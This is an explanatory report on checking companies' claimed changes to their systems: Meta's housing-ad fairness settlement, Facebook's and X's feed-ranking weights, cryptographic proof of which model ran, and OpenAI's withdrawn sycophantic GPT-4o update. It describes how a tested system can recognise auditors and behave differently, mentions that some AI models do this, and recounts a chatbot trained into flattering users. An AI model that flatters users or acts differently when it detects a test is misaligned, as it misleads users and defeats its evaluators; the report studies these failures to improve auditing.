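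The 2022 agreement set no target for how much the VRS had to reduce variance. The two sides had until December to agree on targets, or the agreement would have lapsed. They agreed in January 2023, which extended the settlement to 27 June 2026. The targets are for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance stays within 10% or 5%.

The table's targets are for ads with more than 1,000 impressions and come from a joint letter to the court by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023). The last column comes from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the fifth report by Guidehouse, the outside reviewer.

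| Variance allowed | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 onwards | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, up to 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, up to 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, up to 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, up to 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

A second set of slightly lower targets covers all housing ads with at least 300 impressions. Meta beat those targets by 3.5 to 8 percentage points.

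Meta had to report its coverage every four months. If it missed one target, it had to explain why and how it would fix the problem. If it missed two in a row, the government could begin a dispute process that might end with a court imposing a remedy. None of the Chinese promises to delivery riders included figures, dates and penalties like these.

The targets are levels of coverage, though, and the letter doesn't report what coverage was before the VRS existed, so a coverage of 95.1% doesn't show how much difference the VRS made. Later tests by Imana and colleagues suggest that its effect may be very different for sex and for race. In 15 of their 18 comparisons by sex (83%), variance was below 5% even with the VRS off. That share is almost as high as the final target of 84.5%. The tests used six non-housing ads, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to credit the VRS with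 the whole result for sex.

### What the reviewer checked

Meta proposed the consultancy Guidehouse as reviewer and pays its fees, but the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. The settlement barred anyone who had already worked for either side on the matter from serving as reviewer. It also entitled the reviewer to any information needed to verify whether Meta met the targets. If Meta refused to provide it, the dispute could go to the court as a last resort.

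Guidehouse first invented a data set of 10 million users and 10,000 housing ads and had Meta run its sampling and race estimation on it. Meta's samples had the same mix of men and women as the full data set, and its counts for each race differed from Guidehouse's by at most 0.02%. Guidehouse then recalculated variance and coverage from Meta's real totals for each ad, and the results matched Meta's exactly.

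That match is weak evidence, because both calculations used Meta's totals. Imana and colleagues point out that the reviewer had no access to Meta's internal data and ran no test ads, so it had little way to check whether the totals were right. They say the reviewer "simply computes" the figures, but it also used invented data to test whether Meta's measuring tools worked properly. Those tests couldn't show what the live system had recorded.

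Guidehouse also examined choices that might make the results look better than they were. Raising the threshold for assigning race from 50% to 60% moved coverage in the invented data by up to 2.3 percentage points, in either direction. In the real data, some ads had samples that were too small or counts by sex and by race that didn't match. When Guidehouse counted all of these ads as failures, the largest drop in coverage was from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target of 80.1%. The kinds of error it looked for were therefore unlikely to have changed the verdict.

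The reviewer, Guidehouse, was asked to check only the agreed metrics. It received no information on what the ads cost and was not asked to find out whether more people were seeing them.

### What the settlement leaves out

Imana and colleagues, who work at Princeton and the University of Southern California, argue that Meta could meet every target without giving anyone better access to housing.

One reason is that the settlement counts impressions instead of people. If an ad for a flat appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women have received equal numbers of impressions. If the eligible audience is evenly split between men and women, the variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men as women saw the ad.

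The settlement also allows what researchers call levelling down, or reaching equality by reducing the better-off group's access. Suppose an advertiser has $100, the eligible audience is half women and half men, and nobody sees the ad twice. Without the VRS, each person costs 10 cents to reach. If the VRS raises bids for men, the ad wins auctions against higher-bidding rivals, so reaching a man now costs 15 cents on average and the money runs out sooner.

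| | Women reached | Men reached | Variance | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRS off | 580 | 420 | 8% | 10 cents |
| VRS on | 400 | 400 | 0% | 12.5 cents |
| Same reach, evenly shared | 500 | 500 | 0% | 10 cents |

With the VRS on, the gap closes completely, but 180 fewer women and 20 fewer men see the ad, even though the adjustment was meant to help men. Under the settlement, this outcome gets the same perfect score as the one in the last row, where 80 more men see the ad than before. Meta can produce the worse outcome without any offsetting change, because the extra loss of viewers comes from the way the VRS closes the gap.

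The third problem is that coverage counts an ad with 1,000 impressions as much as one with a million. Since 19% of larger housing ads are allowed to exceed the 10% limit for race, Meta could in theory meet the target even if its biggest campaigns exceeded the limit.

To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues used public data on almost 33,000 US political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. Leaving out the largest 19% of the ads would exempt 78.9% of the impressions, compared with about 19% if the ads were chosen at random.

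This calculation shows what the terms permit, and there is no evidence that Meta did it. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in 2023 that the VRS would operate on all housing ads. Large campaigns may be easier to balance, because the system has more time to correct them. In the 2024 results, ads with more than 1,000 impressions did slightly better than the group that included smaller ones, but that is weak evidence about campaigns with a million impressions. Guidehouse received impression counts for each ad, so it could have compared the sizes of the ads that passed and failed.

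Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the VRS covers only race and sex and considers them separately, so it can miss large disparities between groups defined by both. Suppose the eligible audience has equal numbers of White men, White women, Black men and Black women, and Meta shows an ad only to White men and Black women. Half the impressions go to each sex and half to each race, so both variances are zero, even though White women and Black men never see the ad. Ebadolahi's explainer, published by the advocacy group Upturn, is based on the work of Imana and colleagues, so it isn't a second independent evaluation.

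### Thirty-six pairs of ads

Imana and colleagues also tested the VRS as ordinary advertisers. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the VRS on, and once without the label. Meta requires the label on real housing ads, so they instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, an insurance product and a financial product. They expected the hair ad to reach mostly Black women and the golf ad mostly White men without the VRS.

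Each audience came from North Carolina's public voter records and contained 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black and White men and women. Because Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, the researchers arranged the audiences so they could infer it from location. Each ad ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average. Testing six ads separately for race and sex on three audiences produced 36 pairs.

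The VRS reduced variance by race. Variance exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs with the system off. With it on, variance was below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15 of them.

This result depends partly on an assumption about the eligible audience. The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for it, so they used the average audience of the ads with the VRS on. Those ads would therefore be close to the baseline on average, even if the VRS was steering them all towards the wrong mix of people. But the assumption can't explain why very different ads reached similar audiences, which is strong evidence that the VRS had a substantial effect.

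The VRS also made the ads less effective. With it on, average reach, the number of different people who saw an ad, was 9.82% lower, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people was 12.02% higher. An advertiser with a fixed budget therefore reached fewer people, while Meta could collect the same amount of money.

For the hair ad, the researchers also broke down reach by group. In four of six pairs, both groups saw less of the ad with the VRS on, as in the invented example. In a fifth pair, one group lost a lot of exposure and the other had no matching gain. This is direct evidence of levelling down, but it comes from only one ad, which was not for housing.

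The two copies of each ad had to go to different audiences because they would otherwise have bid against each other. The copies may therefore have faced different competition from other advertisers. Repeating each test on three audiences reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, so the direction of the effect on reach and cost is more reliable than the exact percentages. The size of the effect on real housing ads remains unknown. Meta could measure it by switching off the VRS for a small random share of those ads, if the court allowed that.

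### A weaker version for jobs and credit

Meta extended the VRS to US job and credit ads in October 2023, as Austin (2023) announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*. The settlement didn't require this, and its targets don't apply to those ads.

Imana and colleagues reran the hair ad with each label on three audiences. When it was labelled as a housing ad, 43–44% of the people who saw it were Black. With a job or credit label, the share was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% with no label. The researchers estimated that variance stayed above the 10% limit for housing ads.

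One ad is a small test, but the results were consistent across the three audiences. Meta's announcement that it had launched the VRS for jobs and credit can be true even if the system does much less for those ads than for housing ads. Meta may be using looser limits for them, and readers of the announcement had no published target to check this against.

### Splitting the budget

The researchers also tested a simpler method. They divided the $20 into four budgets of $5 and ran separate campaigns for White men, White women, Black men and Black women. They compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under the VRS, again in 36 pairs. In the great majority of cases, splitting the budget reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

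Fairness therefore doesn't require the higher cost seen under the VRS. But the comparison favours the alternative in one respect, because the researchers knew each voter's recorded race, whereas Meta would have to rely on estimates. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal numbers of impressions, as Imana and colleagues acknowledge.

Most advertisers couldn't split a budget this way themselves, since they don't know the race of their audience and Meta bars them from targeting housing ads by sex. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta do it for them. That could raise a legal problem they don't discuss in their proposal. In its complaint, the government objected to Meta classifying users by protected characteristics, and separate campaigns for each race would require Meta to sort individuals by estimated race. The VRS avoids giving individuals' estimated race to the module that adjusts bids.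 Another remedy would be to keep the VRS and add a rule that an ad's total reach may not fall, with Meta paying part of the cost.

### After June 2026

The settlement's term ended on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have said publicly what happened then or whether the VRS still runs.

Public reporting stopped long before the settlement's term ended. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. A report every four months would have made about ten by the end of the term. The department last updated that page on 21 January 2025, and its New York prosecutors last updated their separate page, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination*, three days later. Meta promised in December 2023 to post further reports on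 its own page, but by July 2026 it had added nothing.

Meta may have kept reporting to the government in private, as the settlement required. The change of president on 20 January 2025 might explain why the department stopped publishing, but this is a guess. With the term over, the settlement no longer requires Meta to run the VRS or meet the targets. Housing law still applies, and the government's promise not to bring a new case over the same allegations has also expired.

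Outsiders could check for themselves whether the VRS is still running. The 36 pairs cost at most $1,440 in advertising, and their published results serve as a baseline. The difference by race was so consistent that a few new pairs would probably be enough. If the copy labelled as a housing ad is now as skewed as the unlabelled one, Meta has switched the system off or weakened it.

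## Facebook's and X's feed ranking: leaked weights, published code and cryptographic proof

Unlike its settlement over housing ads, Meta's best-known change of objective had no numerical targets. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of the company, then called Facebook, announced that News Feed, the ranked list of posts each user sees, would favour "meaningful social interactions" with friends and family. He said research had found that passive use, such as watching videos, was worse for people's well-being. He also expected people to spend less time on the site. That April, *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (Mosseri, 2018), by the head of News Feed, described the aim as making the feed "more about connecting with people".

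Facebook also wanted to reverse a decline in engagement. Comments, likes and reshares had been falling through 2017, and Metz reported for CNN Business that the company drew up the plan that December in response. The two motives can coexist, since people who talk to their friends may be both happier and more active, but they conflict when the posts that make people angry draw the most comments.

### The points behind "meaningful"

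Outsiders learned Facebook's ranking weights in 2021, after a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal documents. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported that a like was worth one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth five, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then applied multipliers based on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

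The table applies these points, without the multipliers, to two invented posts.

| Response | Points each | Family photo | Political insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 60 | 10 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 2 | 15 |
| Total responses | | 67 | 45 |
| Total points | | 145 | 560 |

The photo pleases more people, but the insult gets almost four times as many points because it starts an argument, and the formula gives angry comments the same weight as kind ones.

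Much of the later criticism focused on the "angry" emoji. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook had counted every emoji reaction as five likes since 2017, so this weight was older than the announcement. According to a passage of the article quoted by beSpacific, the company's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

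Facebook later cut the weight of reactions, to between zero and two points by September 2020, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds* notes that the weight of the angry reaction eventually fell to zero, with no effect on engagement. Merrill and Oremus reported that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content. This was an improvement, but comments kept their larger weight. If all 20 reactions to the invented insult were angry, setting their weight to zero would lower its score from 560 to 460, still far above the photo's.

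### A dispute inside the company

The leaked documents leave little doubt that Facebook changed its objective. Time spent on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. According to tests in August 2018, the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. According to one memo, users considered posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

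Other staff thought the change was making the site angrier. In repeated surveys in summer 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had dropped. Researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. The party had a reason to blame Facebook for its own conduct, but researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

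The algorithm gave a post extra credit if it was likely to draw comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. Staff proposed reducing this credit. In early tests, doing so for civic and health information limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. According to a memo from that April, Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version but would not launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the new metric Facebook had introduced to improve well-being.

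Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades and that a ranking change had not caused them. Another spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said Facebook had tested several versions before launch and kept refining the formula, according to Canal Meio. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said any algorithm risked promoting some harmful content.

Stone's point has some experimental support. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, removed reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users saw less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but their political opinions did not measurably change. However, this kind of experiment can't measure the effect the Polish party described, because parties choose what to post according to what works across the whole site. They would have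 kept writing negative posts even if a few thousand users no longer saw reshares.

### What outsiders could see in 2018

Some evidence was available without the leak. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News and 46% at the right-wing site Breitbart, according to the data firm Comscore. These declines fit Facebook's statement that it would show less professional content. In 2019, an outside report found that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many pages, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

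Outsiders could therefore have suspected the problem two years before the leak. They could count a post's comments and angry reactions, but not how many people Facebook had shown it to, so they couldn't easily separate the ranking's effect from readers' mood. One security firm found 43% more insults and threats on Spanish political pages in the 15 months after the Catalan clashes of autumn 2017, but the clashes themselves could explain the increase. Only Facebook had the weights, the user surveys and the results of tests in which some users got the old feed.

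### X publishes its code

Twitter, now X, published part of its ranking code on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* described a standard system for predicting engagement. The formula counted a like as half a repost and a reply that the post's author answered as 75 reposts. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, New York University's centre for research on social media, a boost could double the score of subscribers' posts among people who didn't follow them and quadruple it among followers.

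Readers also found code that measured how often Twitter displayed posts from particular groups of users. Twitter deleted this code from the public version, but the site that hosts it keeps old versions, so anyone could see the deletion. Ordinary users get no such record when a company edits a help page.

The release omitted the trained models and their training data. In *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’* (Robison, 2023), critics said the code was misleading without vital data. The published weights also changed soon after the release.

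In January 2026 X published the code of a new system, whose ranking model, Phoenix, is based on the AI model Grok. Musk promised updates every four weeks with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X’s algorithm source code drops* (2026). heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* described the release in its headline as "Transparency with Gaps". X filled one gap on 13 August, when it added the working weights and the code that filters posts, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

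### Scoring two posts

Phoenix predicts how likely a particular viewer is to take each of about sixty actions, such as liking a post or reporting it. X multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

The table shows scores for two invented posts for one viewer, based on five of these actions. Four of the weights come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the August code. The weight for "not interested" comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, who follows each release.

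| Action | Weight, August 2026 | Bridge photos: chance | Points | Political insult: chance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 12% | 0.060 | 6% | 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 5% | 0.250 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.3% | 0.060 | 0.4% | 0.080 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.4% | −0.173 |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| Total | | | 0.127 | | 0.164 |

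The insult ranks higher because the viewer is likely to reply to it. X then makes further adjustments, one of which multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. If the insult came from such an account and the photos from one the viewer follows, the insult's score would fall to 0.123 and the photos would rank higher.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to counts of what other people did. Some readers missed this and divided 234 by 0.5 to conclude, wrongly, that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so they need a large weight to have any influence.

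By early December X had raised the penalty for "not interested" in four steps, from 43.2 to 55.72, and a like was worth 0.708. If the other weights in the table stayed the same, the photos would now score 0.139 and the insult 0.126. But relative to a like, the penalty has fallen since August, from about 86 likes to 79. X could truthfully announce that it had raised the penalty by 29%, but whether the increase matters depends on which other weights also changed.

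A newly trained model could also cancel the change without altering any published weight. If Phoenix predicted a 0.3% chance, instead of 0.4%, that this viewer would mark the insult "not interested", the penalty would be 0.167, slightly less than in August, and the insult would return to the top.

### What the weights don't tell

Musk has said X aims to maximize "unregretted user-seconds", meaning time people are glad to have spent. None of the weights in these readings of the code applies to regret. The closest are the penalties for muting, blocking, reporting and marking posts "not interested". Each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004 points, whether or not the viewer later regrets it. X puts a survey in some feeds, and its staff could use the answers to choose weights, but outsiders would need to see those answers to tell whether regret had fallen.

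Some current settings are also missing from the public code. X labels posts that fish for replies and, according to its published description, gives them no credit for predicted replies. Mick found that the final switch for this rule was not in the public code. He guesses that it is on, because the code around it is active, but an outsider can't confirm that.

X's head of product, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch that outsiders can run the ranker, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. That lets them study how the published version treats different posts, but X's servers could be running different code. TechNews 科技新報's *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk promised in July 2026 to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches the public code. These reviewers would need access to the servers, as Kakao Mobility's committee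 had, and would have to return often because the code changes every few weeks.

### Tests of the feed itself

Researchers have also studied what X shows people, without relying on its code. In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the ranked feeds of about 800 users with what the same users would have seen in a feed ordered by time. Their paper, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), reports that 62% of the political posts chosen by the algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% in the feed ordered by time. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked. This is more direct evidence about regret than any ranking weight, although X has since replaced the system.

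Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of more than 1,200 volunteers for ten days before the 2024 US election. Showing fewer hostile political posts made people feel warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and showing more had the opposite effect. The experiment did not need X's cooperation, so others could repeat it after any claimed change.

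Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching on the ranked feed moved some political opinions to the right, but switching it off didn't move them back. Outcome data may therefore not reverse as soon as a company repairs its algorithm, since people may keep following the accounts that the old feed recommended.

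The most recent work also suggests that X's predictions are part of the problem. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that a Stanford-led team found the algorithm wrongly treats outrage as interest. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) traces the mismatch between the feed and users' values to tensions within engagement. If people often reply to posts they would rather not have seen, predicting replies more accurately will not help them.

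It is harder to show that X favours particular accounts. Slashdot readers cited research that found views of Musk's posts rose 138% after he endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024. Others replied that the endorsement was major news and would have drawn attention anyway. The code published in 2023 can't settle this, because nobody outside X knows whether X was still using it.

### Proving which model ran

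Cryptography offers a way to connect a published model to the feed on someone's screen. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a stated computation took place without revealing its secret inputs. In April 2023 the computer scientist Daniel Kang and his colleagues described how Twitter could use one:

1. Twitter publishes a commitment to its ranking model. This is a short fingerprint of the model's parameters, the internal numbers set by training. Changing any parameter would change the fingerprint, but nobody can work out the parameters from it.
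2. When Twitter ranks a post for a user, it runs the model on details of the user and the post.
3. It produces a proof of the statement "a model with this fingerprint, given these inputs, produced this output".
4. The user, or anyone else with the proof, checks it in a fraction of a second without seeing the parameters.

A user who suspects that Twitter is hiding a friend's post could request proofs for that post and for those in the feed, then compare the scores. If the missing post scored higher than the others, something other than the ranking model removed it.

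A proof takes far longer to make than to check. In *ZKML*, Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) tested Twitter's 2023 ranking model, which has 48.1 million parameters. Making a proof took 358.7 seconds on a cloud computer with 256 gigabytes of memory. The proof was smaller than seven kilobytes and took 22 milliseconds to check. At that speed, one machine would need about three and a half hours to prove the scores of the 35 posts in a single X feed.

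Proofs for language models have become much faster. In 2024, Chen and colleagues needed about an hour to produce a proof for a small version of GPT-2. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports proving 174 tokens (words or parts of words) a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. The system can reach 1,855 tokens a minute when the work is spread over many machines. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* says that in August 2026 the company Attestable reported 53 tokens a second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on a single H100, a chip for AI work. Attestable has not disclosed which proof system it uses, so outsiders can't yet assess how hard its proofs would be to forge.

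Phoenix is closer to these language models than to Twitter's 2023 ranker. It scores each post without looking at the other candidates, so X could prove a single post's score without proving thousands of others. The weights are public, so anyone who received the proved predictions could do the final addition.

X could record the inputs to each ranking and produce proofs only for feeds that outsiders later pick at random. If X had used a different model for 1% of feeds, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those feeds.

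### Trusting a chip instead

Hardware attestation takes less computation than a mathematical proof because it relies on a chip instead. The software runs in a sealed part of the processor, often called an enclave. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key the manufacturer installed. An outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the published code.

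Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that the H100 can encrypt and isolate all the code and data on it in this way. The ordinary processor that sends it work needs the same protection. Google described such a system for its AI services in November 2025, so the method is already in use.

Attestation usually protects a customer from a cloud provider or an outside attacker. To check a feed, it would have to protect the public from the company that physically controls the servers. According to noze, Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the guarantees for its H100 chip. A large platform has the time, staff and machines to attempt such an attack, so an inspector should treat attestation as strong evidence rather than proof.

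### Honest computation on dishonest inputs

Both methods establish only that a particular program ran. X could prove that it used the published weights every time, even if its feed made people miserable. Facebook could likewise have proved in 2018 that it used its chosen weights while giving every angry comment 30 points.

A proof can be valid even if someone has tampered with the model's inputs. Suppose X's ranker uses a label that marks an account as a likely spammer. If an employee attaches the label to a critic's account, the model will lower the critic's posts as designed, and the proof will be valid. To catch this, a proof would have to trace each input back to signed records of what users did. Kang and his colleagues acknowledged that other parts of the system would need checking too. On X these include the search for candidate posts, the filters applied after ranking and the software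 that inserts ads.

X could also give journalists one fingerprint and everyone else another. A public log would prevent this by letting everyone check that they had received the same fingerprint. The log would also show when X changed its model, but not what each change did.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extends cryptographic proofs to whole audits. The company reveals its model's design but keeps the parameters and data secret, and it proves the result of a test that outsiders chose, such as one for whether it had censored certain posts. This could show that a new model gives hostile posts less prominence than the old one, if the company had committed to the old one in time.

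### When the system recognises the test

An outside test fails if the company can tell auditors from ordinary users. The company could run one system for the public and a better one for anyone it recognises as an auditor. If it recognises every auditor, they receive exactly the answers they would get from an honest company that ran the better system for everyone. No analysis of those answers, however many the auditors collect, can distinguish the two companies.

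Volkswagen did this with diesel cars. Its engine software detected official emissions tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the running time and the air pressure, and switched on the full pollution controls during the test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the software cut back those controls on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment on ordinary roads.

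A social network has better clues than a steering wheel. Auditors often use new, automated accounts with no friends, and platforms already look for such accounts in order to block spam. There is no evidence that Facebook or X has used this ability to deceive auditors. (Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test.)

A platform that recognises only some of an auditor's accounts can still be caught cheating, but the auditor needs more observations. Suppose a platform promises that hostile posts will fill no more than 20% of the feed, but gives ordinary users 30%. If it recognises none of the auditor's accounts, the auditor needs about 64 independent observations for the ten-point gap to be twice the typical chance error. If it recognises 80% of them and shows those accounts exactly 20%, the auditor measures 22% on average and needs about 1,600 observations for the two-point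 gap to meet the same threshold.

Choosing audit queries more carefully may not help. In *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?*, Godinot and colleagues (2024) proved that if a platform's model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no method of choosing queries beats random sampling for estimating whether the platform treats groups equally.

Collecting feeds from real users, as Milli and colleagues did, is the closest equivalent to a road test. To cheat, the platform would have to guess in advance which users would donate their feeds, although a browser extension may let it identify some of them. Inspectors can also demand logs of what the platform showed ordinary users and compare them with what it showed the test accounts.

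Another defence is to encrypt the auditor's queries so that the company can process them without reading them. Chen and colleagues describe this kind of computation as extremely resource-intensive and, as of 2024, workable only for very small tasks. Ordinary users' queries would also have to be encrypted, because otherwise the company could identify the auditor by the encryption.

Committing to a single model prevents the company from swapping f for g, but the company can still build both into one program, as Volkswagen did. If the model's inputs include the age of an account, it can give new accounts a milder feed. An auditor with inside access could test for this by rerunning the committed model on a real user's inputs with only the account's age changed.

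### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires all platforms to state the main parameters of their recommendation systems and the reasons for their relative importance. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram and X. These platforms must assess the risks their systems create, pay for an independent audit every year and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. They must also explain how they design and test their algorithms if the European Commission asks. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

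Approved researchers can request internal data to study risks to society, but the detailed rules took effect only on 29 October 2025, more than seven years after Facebook changed its feed. A researcher could now ask for the kind of user surveys and experiments that Haugen leaked, although a platform may object that the request would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

A yearly audit is better suited to checking a platform's procedures than its ranking weights. X's penalty for "not interested" had five different values between August and December 2026, so an auditor who tested the feed once in that period would have seen only one of them. To check a claimed change, an auditor would need the full history of the weights.

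In January 2025 the European Commission ordered X to hand over internal documents on its recommendation system and recent changes to it, and to preserve records of any further changes until the end of the year. Preservation matters because if a company deletes its old settings, there is no baseline for checking what changed. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation to X's switch to a ranking system based on Grok.

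The Commission also fined X €120 million in December 2025, its first fine under the Act. The fine was for misleading blue check marks, a defective archive of ads and obstacles to researchers' use of public data, not for how X ranks posts.

Meta's case has moved more slowly. In April 2024 the Commission opened an investigation that covered, among other things, Meta's practice of giving political content less prominence. In October 2025 it reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. A Dutch court acted faster on the feed itself. That same month, in a suit brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, it ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose a feed without profiling and to stop switching them back. Users can check compliance by choosing that feed, then closing and reopening the app to see whether their choice was kept.

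## OpenAI's claims to have retrained ChatGPT to protect users

ChatGPT has no formula comparable to the ranking weights that X can publish. It runs on a language model, whose objective matters only during training. In 2025 OpenAI promised to stop ChatGPT from flattering users, and later said it had sharply reduced bad replies to people in distress.

### How a chatbot gets its objective

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. Engineers start with a model that has learned from a large body of text, then train it on ideal replies written by people or other models. Next, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The ratings come from reward signals, such as a check on whether an answer is correct or a measure of whether users like it.

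The relative weights of these signals matter in the same way as w did in the invented dispatcher. OpenAI hasn't published its own rule, but suppose someone asks about a weak business plan and training rates two possible replies like this:

reward = main rating + v × user rating

| Reply | Main rating | User rating | Reward if v = 0 | Reward if v = 0.25 | Reward if v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
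| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.925 | 1.30 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.825 | 1.50 |

Once v passes 0.5, training favours the flattering reply, even though the main rating still has a weight of 1. A company can therefore reduce one signal's influence by adding another, without changing the first signal's weight.

A chatbot's objective is harder to determine than the dispatcher's. The ratings often come from other trained models, and retraining one of those models changes the objective without changing v. The ideal replies shape behaviour too, but no weight in this formula represents them. OpenAI can also change ChatGPT without training it, by editing the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation), adding filters or sending some messages to a different model. An inspector would need a dated history of all of these.

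Researchers usually blame flattery, which they call sycophancy, on training with human preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three small open models, using copies saved after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' scores on three flattery tests were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, OLMo 3, the score for agreeing with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% after a later stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

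A company could therefore drop user ratings from its training objective and still have a chatbot that flatters users. But the models in the study are far smaller than ChatGPT's and were not trained on its users' ratings, so the study can't show what went wrong at OpenAI.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

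In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it said that the update had combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

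OpenAI's account is unusually specific, and more credible because the company blames its own decisions. But OpenAI called it an early assessment and gave neither the weights nor any measurement of flattery before and after the update. Exactly what was new is also unclear, because OpenAI described thumbs ratings in its first post as a normal part of training. The flattering version was in general use for only a few days, so outsiders had little time to record its behaviour and test the explanation.

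OpenAI's automated tests had looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company decided to trust the users' reaction. Their reaction was a poor check on this update, because one of its new reward signals had trained the model to win users' approval.

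OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if users liked the model. It also said it would let volunteers try some updates early, announce even subtle ones with their known limitations, and weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. Outsiders can read the announcements, but they would need to see the training records to check how heavily OpenAI weighs long-term satisfaction.

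### A reward for less flattery

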